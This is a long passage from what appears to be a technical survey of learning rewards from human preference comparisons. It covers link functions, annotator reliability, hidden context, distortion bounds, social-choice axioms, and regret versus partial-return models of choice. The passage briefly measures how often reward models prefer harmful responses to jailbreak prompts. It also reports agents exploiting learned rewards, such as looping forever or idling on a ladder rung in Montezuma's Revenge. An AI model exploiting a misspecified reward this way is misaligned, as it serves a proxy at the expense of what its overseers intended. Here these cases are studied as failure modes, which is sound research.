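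Under smoothness conditions, the method approaches a policy that small changes cannot improve, which may not be the best policy overall. The error bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters. One part of the bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of votes per update, so halving that part takes 16 times as many votes. Every update also needs fresh comparisons, so the method can't train on an existing dataset.

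The experiments trained small policy networks on two simulated robots, starting from a policy that imitated an expert and using one simulated comparison per update. The table shows average returns over 50 runs. The closest competitor, ZPG, searches in the same way but assumes a logistic link to estimate the size of each improvement.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic link | HalfCheetah, linear link | Hopper, logistic link | Hopper, linear link |
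|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| DPO with fresh comparisons | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG was slightly better when its assumed link was correct, but when the link was linear it lost 22 percent of its return on HalfCheetah and 8 percent on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost 3 percent or less. The standard approach did so poorly with both links that we can learn little about misspecification from its results. The evolution strategy, which keeps whichever policy wins a comparison and assumes no link, also lost 22 percent on Hopper, so a wrong link may not explain all of the other methods' losses.

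### When the order is enough

Some uses of a reward model require only that it rank responses correctly, not that it recover the differences in reward between them. In best-of-$N$ sampling, for example, a language model writes $N$ responses and the system returns the one with the highest score, so any reward that ranks responses correctly gives the same result. Sun and colleagues call this property order consistency and argue that it should be the goal of reward modelling.

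Knowing only the order of the scores is not enough for training with a KL penalty. Squaring the scores 1.5, 1 and 0 preserves their order and leaves best-of-$N$ sampling unchanged. But with a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, it raises the probability that the optimal policy chooses A, which has the highest score, from 55 to 72 percent.

Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier instead of using the Bradley–Terry loss. They split each comparison into two examples, a response that won and a response that lost, and train the classifier to predict whether a response won. The log-odds of winning serve as the reward. Any standard classifier works, including decision trees, whereas a Bradley–Terry model has to process both responses together during training.

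With unlimited data and a flexible classifier, this score depends on how often a response beats the responses it is compared with. If both responses in a comparison are independent draws and people choose according to one reward, the score ranks responses correctly for any increasing link. A Bradley–Terry fit with a separate score for each response has the same guarantee, so the classifier is no more robust to a wrong link in this case. It is less robust when some pairs are compared much more often than others, because it ignores which responses each one was compared with. In the earlier example with almost no A–C pairs, B wins a larger share of its comparisons than A, so the classifier ranks B first, while the Bradley–Terry fit ranks A first.

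Sun and colleagues also bound how often a model's ranking can be wrong, but the bound applies only if the model agrees with more than 85 percent of annotations. No model can reach that level if annotators make random mistakes more than 15 percent of the time. In the experiments, annotators' error rates ranged from 5 to 38 percent.

Those experiments comprised more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, on helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used an existing reward model to simulate annotators and tested each learned reward by best-of-500 sampling. The classifiers generally selected better responses than the Bradley–Terry model, and their performance fell less as annotators made more mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong. But the simulated annotators used a logistic link, which the Bradley–Terry model assumes,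 so the classifiers' advantage cannot come from avoiding a wrong link. It more likely reflects how the methods behave with limited, noisy data.

Comparing responses to different prompts also produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The gain was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. The simulated annotator scored every response on one scale, which made comparisons across prompts easy, but people might struggle to say whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre poem.

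### Noise that depends on the pair

A single-index model assumes that two pairs with the same difference in reward are equally hard to judge. If this is false, a flexible link can make the ranking worse while improving the fit. In the example with percentages of 60, 90 and 70, the Bradley–Terry fit ties A and B when annotators compare all pairs equally often. Fitting the scores and an increasing link together produces a link that is flat near zero and predicted percentages of 50, 90 and 70. The average KL divergence falls from 0.028 to 0.007, but B now scores slightly higher than A, although most people prefer A.

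Manski's approach allows the noise to vary between pairs, as long as people pick the better option more than half the time. The data then show which option in each pair is better, but the size of the majority no longer indicates the size of the difference. If the reward is a weighted sum of features that vary enough, knowing which option is better in each pair is still enough to determine the weights up to scale. The error falls as $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four.

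For flexible rewards such as neural networks, the signs are generally not enough. Kallus points out that many rewards can agree on which option is better in every pair and still lead to different policies. Training on the signs produces a policy that suits one of these rewards, and that policy can still be useful.

If preferences run in a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), no reward function can match the direction of every preference. A link-free fit still returns scores, and Sign-SZPO could keep circling, because each step along the cycle wins the vote against the previous one. Avoiding this problem requires an objective that uses neither a single score nor a link function.

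## What happens when annotators differ?

A preference dataset usually combines answers from many people. Even if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the combined answers generally do not. The consequences depend on whether annotators share one reward and differ only in how reliably they judge, or want different things.

Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for everyone. Half the annotators are careful, with a temperature of 1/3, and half are careless, with a temperature of 2.

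| Pair | Careful annotators pick the first | Careless annotators pick the first | All annotators | Log-odds for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 95.3% | 62.2% | 78.8% | 1.31 |
| B against C | 95.3% | 62.2% | 78.8% | 1.31 |
| A against C | 99.8% | 73.1% | 86.4% | 1.85 |

Under a single Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for A against C would be 1.31 + 1.31 = 2.62 instead of 1.85.

If both groups see the same pairs, the pooled choice probability still depends only on the difference in reward. An average of several logistic curves is another increasing, symmetric curve, so the model has the wrong link function, but the ranking is still correct if annotators compare all pairs equally often. The ranking can be wrong if reliability varies with the pair. Suppose careful annotators compare only B with C, careless ones compare only A with C, and nobody compares A with B. The fitted reward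 for B is 3 higher than for C, while the fitted reward for A is only 1 higher than for C, so the model wrongly ranks B above A.

If annotators have different rewards, their pooled answers can be impossible to fit with a single reward. For example, suppose three equally large groups have rewards for A, B and C of (4, 2, 0), (0, 4, 2) and (2, 0, 4), all with a temperature of 1. Two groups prefer A to B by 2 and the third prefers B to A by 4, so 59 percent of answers favour A. Likewise, 59 percent favour B over C and 59 percent favour C over A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each annotator's own reward is consistent.

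### Estimating each annotator's reliability

If annotators share a reward, an analyst who knows who gave each answer can estimate a separate temperature for each person. With $\gamma_s$ as the reliability of annotator $s$, the inverse of the temperature, the model is

$$P(i \succ j \mid s) = \sigma\big(\gamma_s (r_i - r_j)\big).$$

A reliability of 0 describes someone who answers at random, and a negative value describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. In an older model, Crowd-BT (2013), each annotator instead reverses a fixed share of answers. The two models differ most on easy pairs. Someone who reverses a tenth of answers picks the better option at most 90 percent of the time, but even someone with a high temperature makes almost no mistakes once the difference is large enough.

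Platforms often measure reliability with test questions whose answers they already know. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate rewards and reliabilities together without such questions. Their algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between two updates. With the rewards held fixed, it sets each annotator's reliability to

$$\gamma_s = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2},$$

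where $d_i$ is the current score of the option the annotator picked in comparison $i$ minus the score of the other option, and $\kappa_i$ is a positive weight computed from the previous estimates. Someone whose picks have no relation to the scores gets a reliability near 0. With the reliabilities held fixed, the algorithm then solves a system of linear equations for the rewards. At the solution, predicted wins equal observed wins as in an ordinary fit, except that each answer counts in proportion to its annotator's reliability.

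The likelihood never decreases as the algorithm runs, but the algorithm may stop short of the best fit. Shejole and colleagues report that in experiments on synthetic and real data, it outperformed earlier methods and still performed well when many annotators were random or adversarial. As in an ordinary fit, the scale of the rewards is arbitrary. Reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability also leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the analyst cannot tell from comparisons alone whether the crowd is mostly honest or mostly adversarial, and has to assume one or the other.

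These models treat disagreement as error. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A to B by 2 units of reward and the rest prefer B to A by the same amount. The model can fit both groups perfectly by giving the minority a reliability of −1. It then counts the minority's votes for B as evidence for A.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) allows more general errors. In each of $T$ rounds, $M$ sources compare the agent's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. A source's choice probabilities may differ from those of an ideal annotator in any way, as long as the differences add up to at most $\omega$ over all rounds. The measure of success is regret, the agent's total shortfall compared with the best policy.

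Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the algorithm's regret is at most $\sqrt{T/M}+\omega$, and no algorithm can guarantee less than the larger of the two terms. Regret from pooling all labels as if they were unbiased can reach $\omega\sqrt T$, up to a maximum of $T$. With $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, $M = 4$ sources and $\omega = 20$, these formulas give 70 for the algorithm and 2,000 for pooling. Adding sources reduces only the $\sqrt{T/M}$ term. Even a small disagreement requires a large budget $\omega$ if it lasts, since a source that is off by one percentage point in all 10,000 rounds needs a budget of 100.

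### A mild majority and a strong minority

When annotators want different things, there is no ideal annotator to recover, so a single reward has to combine their preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. It can be the annotator's identity, a fact only the annotator knows, or the instructions for that batch of labels. They prove, by the argument given earlier for any choice probabilities, that a Bradley–Terry model fit to pooled data ranks options by Borda score.

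In their main example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 20 percent of users have low incomes and gain 10 from this information, while the rest find it a slight nuisance and lose 1. Including it gives an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But if everyone picks the option they prefer, including it wins only 20 percent of comparisons, and the fit scores it lower than leaving it out.

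Noise in people's choices can partly reveal how strongly they feel. If every user follows the Bradley–Terry model with a temperature of 1, low-income users pick the information almost always and the others pick it 27 percent of the time. The information wins 41.5 percent of comparisons, and its fitted score is 0.34 below the alternative's. But raising the low-income users' gain from 10 to 100 would barely change this, because they already choose the information nearly every time.

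Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the pattern by showing that, when choices are noiseless, an option's Borda score is its average percentile across people's individual rankings. A percentile cannot exceed 100, however much someone benefits. Whether this cap is a flaw depends on the case. Maximising average utility would help the low-income students, but it would give great influence to people with extreme preferences.

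Pooling annotators' comparisons still ranks options by average utility if each person's departure from that average is drawn independently from the same distribution for every option, under a mild condition on that distribution. In the Pell Grant example, the departures are much larger for one option than for the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility even if a majority in every pair prefers the option with the higher average utility.

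No method can always find the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. If low-income users gained 2 instead of 10, noiseless choices would be the same, but the average gain would be −0.4. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) find that even minimal information about annotators improves the result, and that feedback from every type of user on each comparison makes it possible to learn the best single policy. However, they prove that no loss that trains the policy directly, as DPO does, can both learn that policy and use data efficiently.

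Another approach is to learn several rewards. *MiCRo* (2025) models the data as a mixture of Bradley–Terry models whose weights depend on the prompt. But pairwise comparisons from unlabelled annotators are not in general enough to identify which groups a population contains. According to a result that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes to Qin and colleagues, identifying the groups requires rankings of at least three responses.

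### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, each response $a$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $s_a$, and the model predicts that people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right).$$

A wide distribution indicates that something missing from the input affects how people judge the response. A second version, called categorical, learns a probability for each of several fixed scores.

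They tested both on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which half of the comparisons are about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. For the normal version, the responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores after training on helpfulness alone, 0.77 on harmlessness alone and 0.53 on both together. The lower share on the combined data revealed the mixture, even though training did not use information about which label belonged to which task.

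The researchers also collected pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
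| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, lowest 1% of scores | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring each response by the low end of its reward distribution penalises responses that do well on one criterion and badly on the other. This helps to avoid harmful answers to jailbreaks, but it would also penalise information about Pell Grants, which divides users too.

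### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the worst-case ratio of achievable to actual average utility. In their model, a user picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(x)-u(y)))$, where utilities lie between 0 and 1 and a higher sharpness $k$ means less noise. The table gives the bounds on distortion for large $k$ and unlimited data, when the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting. The goal of Nash learning is a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time.

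| | RLHF and DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on KL divergence | Between about $k$ and $k^2/4$ | About $k/2$ |
| Limited KL divergence | At least exponential in $k$ | About $k/2$ |

If each user makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee that the best option's average utility is less than about $k/2$ times that of the option it chooses. For example, suppose $k$ is 5, and 9.2 percent of users value one option at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining users value that option at 0 and all others at 0.04. Every pair then splits almost exactly evenly, so the data don't show which option is special. But its average utility is 0.092, about 2.5 times the 0.036 of the others. This happens because the logistic function is curved, so the majority's mild preference shifts choice probabilities 2.5 times as much per unit of utility as the minority's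 strong one.

Nash learning incurs this factor once, because its policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best allowed policy. The upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit contains the factor twice, because a Borda score measures an option only against the average opponent. The proof therefore has to compare the winner with the average opponent, and then the average opponent with the best option.

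The exponential loss has another cause. Let $k$ be 10, and suppose nearly everyone values $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 0.1, 0 and 1, while two users in 10,000 value $b$ at 1 and both $a$ and $c$ at 0. Both $a$ and $b$ almost always lose to $c$, but because of those few users, $b$ beats $c$ in 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons and $a$ beats $c$ in 2.2. If $c$ is 100,000 times as common in the data as $a$ or $b$, the fit depends almost entirely on comparisons with $c$ and scores $b$ above $a$, even though 73 percent would pick $a$ over $b$ in a direct comparison.

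Now suppose the reference policy is equally likely to produce a or b and almost never produces c. A KL limit of 0.69 lets training move nearly all the probability to b, whose average utility is 0.0002. Moving it to a instead would have given an average utility of 0.1, which is 500 times as high.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to this mismatch between the distribution of responses in the comparisons and that of the reference policy. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They analyse RLHF with rewards clipped at fixed limits. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the two distributions. For a representative range of KL penalties, distortion grows in proportion to $kB$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the distributions match, it grows only in proportion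 to $k$, the best possible rate.

The reply means that the most alarming bound does not apply to developers who collect comparisons of their own reference model's responses. Those who reuse comparisons of another model's responses may still have a large mismatch. The unavoidable factor of about $k/2$ also remains in the worst case.

### Should the majority's choice win?

Average utility is only one standard for combining preferences. Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, often starts from axioms that a fair rule should satisfy. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two such axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the learned reward must rank the preferred response higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on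 every pair of responses, and the reward model can represent that ranking, the learned reward must produce it.

When each response has its own score and annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit satisfies the first axiom but can violate the second. It does so in the earlier example of 60, 90 and 70 percent, where it gives A and B the same score although most people prefer A to B.

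Ge and colleagues prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the fit can violate both axioms. The result covers a broad class of convex losses, so replacing the logistic loss with another common one does not help. The following example uses the idea of their proof. Responses a, b and c have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and d is almost identical to c, with features (−0.01, 0.005). A 60 percent majority gives the two features weights of 1 and 3, and the minority gives them weights of −1 and 0. Everyone prefers d to c, the majority for its second feature and the minority for its first. If every pair is compared equally often and choices are noiseless, the fitted weights are about 0.19 and 0.13, which put c above d. The comparisons with a and b largely determine the weights, because c and d are too similar for the comparison between them to have much effect. Their similarity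 also means that ranking them wrongly does almost no harm here.

One remedy is to replace all the votes on a pair with a single vote for the majority's choice. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores majority consistency for linear rewards but not Pareto optimality. To satisfy both axioms, they adapt the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat by majority. Their version fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers only the options that some set of weights can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and it chooses the one with the most majority wins. They present the work as theory and do not claim that it outperforms RLHF. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) develops a practical algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

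Xiao, Shi and colleagues argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) that ordinary data collection already avoids part of the problem. Developers usually collect only one label per pair, so each recorded win rate is 0 or 1. If every pair of responses has one label and each response has its own score, the fit ranks responses by their number of wins, which is the Copeland rule. A response that wins all its recorded comparisons therefore gets the highest score. For pairs with several labels, Xiao and colleagues recommend using the majority label, which satisfies both axioms when scores are unrestricted.

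But a single label may not match the majority. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A to B, 90 percent prefer B to C, and 70 percent prefer A to C. With one label per pair, A wins both its comparisons only 42 percent of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 36 percent of the time, and the labels form a cycle 19 percent of the time. A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If the same three kinds of response appear on thousands of prompts and the model can distinguish only the kinds, the single labels average out to the original percentages, and A and B tie again.

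Majority rules can also conflict with average utility. In the Pell Grant example, any rule that follows the majority ranks the information last, although including it has the higher average utility. Using majority labels discards the 41.5 percent of answers that favoured including it.

A policy can vary its responses, so Xiao and colleagues also consider how often it should give each one. They suggest that if 60 percent of people prefer one of two responses, the policy could give it 60 percent of the time. Standard training does this when the reference policy is uniform and the KL penalty strength $\beta$ is 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that a weaker penalty exaggerates the majority's share. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives the majority's choice 98 percent of the time, even though the Bradley–Terry model fits this pair exactly.

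## Do people judge behaviour by the reward it collects?

Christiano and colleagues assumed that contractors judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards the agent collects during it. People may also consider where the agent started and where it ended up. In a competing account, people judge a clip by its regret, the expected reward the agent loses by behaving as it does in the clip instead of optimally.

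Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal 10 steps away. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so if people judged by partial return, they would pick each clip half the time. The regret of the first clip is 0, because the agent made no mistake. The regret of the second is 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

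### The two formulas

Let $h$ be a segment with states $s_0,\dots,s_T$, actions $a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}$ and rewards $r_0,\dots,r_{T-1}$, and let $h'$ be another segment of the same length. Under the partial-return model,

$$P(h \succ h') = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t - \sum_t r'_t\Big).$$

Regret requires two further quantities. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ onwards if the agent acts optimally. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total if the agent first takes action $a$ and then acts optimally. The difference $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, called the optimal advantage, is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, define the regret of a segment as

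$$\text{regret}(h) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t),$$

and propose that people choose according to

$$P(h \succ h') = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(h') - \text{regret}(h)\big).$$

If every action has a certain outcome, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ equals $r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})$. The values of the states in the middle then cancel, which leaves

$$\text{regret}(h) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big).$$

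In the example, a state's optimal value is minus its distance from the goal. The regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0 for the clip that approaches the goal and −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4 for the other. The regret model therefore predicts that people pick the first clip 98 percent of the time.

The models' predictions also differ when the outcome depends on luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one in a thousand chance of winning 100. A clip in which the agent buys a ticket and wins has a partial return of 99, so the partial-return model predicts that people will almost always prefer it to a clip in which the agent buys nothing. But buying a ticket loses 0.9 on average, so the winning clip still has a regret of 0.9, and the regret model predicts that people will choose it 29 percent of the time. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training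 or interface design can influence which one they judge.

### The delivery experiment

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants drove a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid, then compared clips of the van moving. The researchers described the rewards as dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the episode. Every other move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, while a coin added $1 and a roadblock subtracted another $1.

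Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers and excluded participants who scored poorly on questions about the task or preferred hitting a sheep. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The researchers had chosen the pairs in two rounds, using different methods. They ran the second round only to help the partial-return model, which had produced policies worse than random behaviour when trained on the first round alone.

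Because the researchers knew the true rewards, they could test how well each model predicted people's choices without first learning a reward. They fitted only the scale of the rewards and measured the average negative log-likelihood on held-out data. It was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial-return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model therefore assigned a typical probability of about 57 percent to the answers people gave, and the partial-return model about 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so neither model predicted individual choices well.

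A separate test compared pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, measured by the optimal value at the end minus the optimal value at the start, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is direct evidence that partial return leaves out something people care about. Because the test combined the start and end values in one number, it does not show how much each matters.

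The researchers also learned reward functions from the choices and computed the best policy for each. Fitting the regret model is harder, because optimal values change with the estimated reward. To avoid solving the task again at every update, they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They calculated in advance how much of each feature every policy in a collection would accumulate from each state. The highest weighted total among those policies then approximates the optimal value for any candidate weights.

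With 181 or more preferences, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model's policies usually earned slightly more. With about 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. The gap in predictive accuracy mattered mainly when data were scarce. The participants had learned the rewards and practised the task, so they probably understood it better than many annotators understand theirs. But the researchers designed the task so that the best move was hard to find from most positions, which should have put the regret model at a disadvantage.

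### What unlimited choices would reveal

Knox and colleagues also compared how much one could learn from people's choices if they followed each model exactly. They call a choice model identifiable if unlimited choices between all pairs of segments of a given length determine which policies are optimal.

The regret model is identifiable. Choices reveal how segments rank by regret, and the top-ranked segments have zero regret, so they contain only optimal actions. Since the data include every possible segment, they show which actions are optimal in each state. The proof works with or without noise, as long as people pick the segment with lower regret more than half the time. It assumes that the algorithm knows how the environment responds to actions, since optimal values depend on this.

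The partial-return model can fail in three ways. One is when people's choices have no noise. Suppose the agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some amount. People who judge by partial return prefer a clip of the win to the safe option, and the safe option to a clip of the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the win is 11. Noise would help, because how often people made each choice would reveal the size of the win.

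The second failure occurs even with noise. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the choice probabilities stay the same. The added constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length. But in the grid example, raising the reward per step from −1 to +1 makes the agent avoid the goal to keep collecting rewards. In grid tasks that end at a goal, the partial-return model performed very badly without a workaround for this problem.

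The third failure concerns the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If segments are only one step long, $\gamma$ does not affect their partial returns, so we cannot infer $\gamma$ from choices between them.

These proofs assume that people follow a given model and show what their choices would then reveal. The delivery experiment provides evidence about whether people do follow it.

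### Mistaking regret for reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, point out that if people choose by regret but developers fit the usual partial-return model, the fit learns the optimal advantage. Both models add up one number per step and apply the logistic function to the difference between the sums. In the regret model, that number is the optimal advantage, so a flexible reward model can match the choices perfectly by assigning $A^*(s,a)$ to each step. A test on held-out comparisons would show no error, even though the model has not learned the reward.

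Using the advantage as a reward can nevertheless be harmless. By definition,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This is the true reward plus the (discounted) change in $V^*$ from one state to the next. Adding the change in a function of the state is called potential shaping, and it leaves the best policies unchanged. Without discounting, the added terms in an episode cancel except for the value of the final state, which is 0, minus the value of the first. Every policy's expected total from a given start therefore falls by the same amount, $V^*(s_0)$, and the policy order stays the same.

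In the grid example, the true reward is −1 for every step. The advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal, −1 for staying in place and −2 for a step away, so it shows immediately whether a move was good. Knox and colleagues found that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on the advantage instead of the true reward. Reinforcement learning is also unnecessary, because the agent can take the action with the highest advantage in each state.

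Comparisons of equally long segments can't reveal whether the fit has added a constant to the reward for every step, and this can change what the agent does. In the grid example, the agent still heads for the goal if the fit adds 0.5. If it adds 1.5, a step forward earns 1.5 and a step back earns −0.5. The agent then earns 1 per round trip by going back and forth forever, so it never reaches the goal. Subtracting too much from each step's reward can make an agent end an episode that it should continue.

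Knox and colleagues expected the outcome to depend on whether the agent can find a loop with a positive total, and this predicted the deviations in performance well in 1,080 runs. They partly fixed the problem by letting segments continue past the end of an episode with extra steps that earn nothing, because comparisons with these segments help to determine the constant. This greatly improved the policies, but some bias towards or against ending episodes remained. Taking the action with the highest learned advantage avoids the problem entirely, since a constant does not change which action scores highest, but this approach is justified only if people choose by regret.

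### When people misjudge what comes next

The regret model assumes that people know how the environment works and what the best policy would do. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider this untenable in many applications, since one reason to build AI systems is to help where people cannot find good decisions themselves. They propose that people judge a segment by its bootstrapped return,

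$$\sum_t r_t + V(s_T),$$

where $V$ is the person's own estimate of the reward that will follow. It may be wrong.

The following table compares the three scores for clips from the grid example, assuming that the person's estimates are correct.

| Distance from the goal at the start and end | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 8 | −2 | 0 | −10 |
| 10, then 12 | −2 | 4 | −14 |
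| 12, then 10 | −2 | 0 | −12 |
| 8, then 10 | −2 | 4 | −12 |

For two clips with the same start, regret and bootstrapped return predict the same choices. Their predictions differ for the last two clips, which end in the same place. The regret model predicts that 98 percent of the time people pick the clip that approached the goal, while bootstrapped return predicts an even split.

The two models also differ in how they handle false beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. They therefore prefer a clip where the robot moves to the left edge. An algorithm that is given the real layout and fits the regret model will infer that the left edge is itself rewarding. An algorithm that fits bootstrapped return can attribute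 the choice to $V$ instead and leave the reward at the left edge unchanged.

The algorithm can distinguish $r$ from $V$ because rewards count at every step of a segment, but $V$ counts only at the end. If two segments end in the same state, $V$ cancels and the choice depends on rewards alone. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the learned reward ranks long-run outcomes as the person does, under two assumptions. The person's preferences over endless futures must follow some reward function, and the person must prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. The imagined future can be unrealistic, as long as the person applies the same beliefs to every segment and those beliefs imply that the starting point makes no difference in the long run.

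The method was tested on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 by 5 grid, though one of them believed that the grid wraps around. It recovered the same reward from both, but even on this tiny grid it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when $V$ had larger differences between states, and faster when both segments in each pair ended in the same state.

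Marklund and Van Roy also examine what happens when developers fit a model that differs from how people choose. The table shows whether unlimited data would lead to a reward that matches people's preferences.

| People choose by | Fitting partial return | Fitting regret | Fitting bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
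| Bootstrapped return | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

Fitting bootstrapped return is the safest choice in the table because it includes partial return as the special case where $V$ is 0 everywhere. However, it requires learning a second function from the same data.

### Mistaking value for reward

If people judge by bootstrapped return, fitting the usual partial-return model can do much more harm than if they judge by regret. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study comparisons between single steps from the same state, with a reward that depends only on the state. They prove that if such comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The agent therefore gets reward for being in a promising state, whether or not anything good follows.

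They illustrate the danger with three states. In a common state, which earns 0, the agent can try to move to a preparatory state, but each attempt rarely succeeds. The preparatory state gives a reward of −1 per step and leads to a goal with a large reward, after which the agent returns to the common state. If the chance of success is one in 15 and the goal is worth 20, the best policy always tries to move on and earns an average of 1.12 per step.

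| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Preparatory | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

The learned reward for the preparatory state is high because the goal is only one step away. An agent trained on this reward stays in that state and collects a learned reward of 16.8 per step, whereas moving on would average only 2.1. The agent's true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same happens when the learned reward includes a small, fixed share of the value function, provided the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to return to.

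The advantage avoids this trap because it subtracts the value of the current state at every step. An agent that stays in a good position therefore gains nothing more from having reached it, whereas with the value function as the reward, it would be rewarded for the same position at every step.

If actions have deterministic outcomes and every comparison is between single steps from the same state, regret and bootstrapped return predict the same choices. Both the advantage and the value of the next state fit those choices perfectly, so the choices alone don't determine which one a reward model will learn. A model whose only input is the state the agent reaches has to learn that state's value. Comparing segments with different starting states would distinguish regret from bootstrapped return.

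Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on rewards learned from human feedback. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Reaching the top is a sign of progress that the agent can repeat without limit, whereas finishing the level ends the game.

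### Learning a policy from regret

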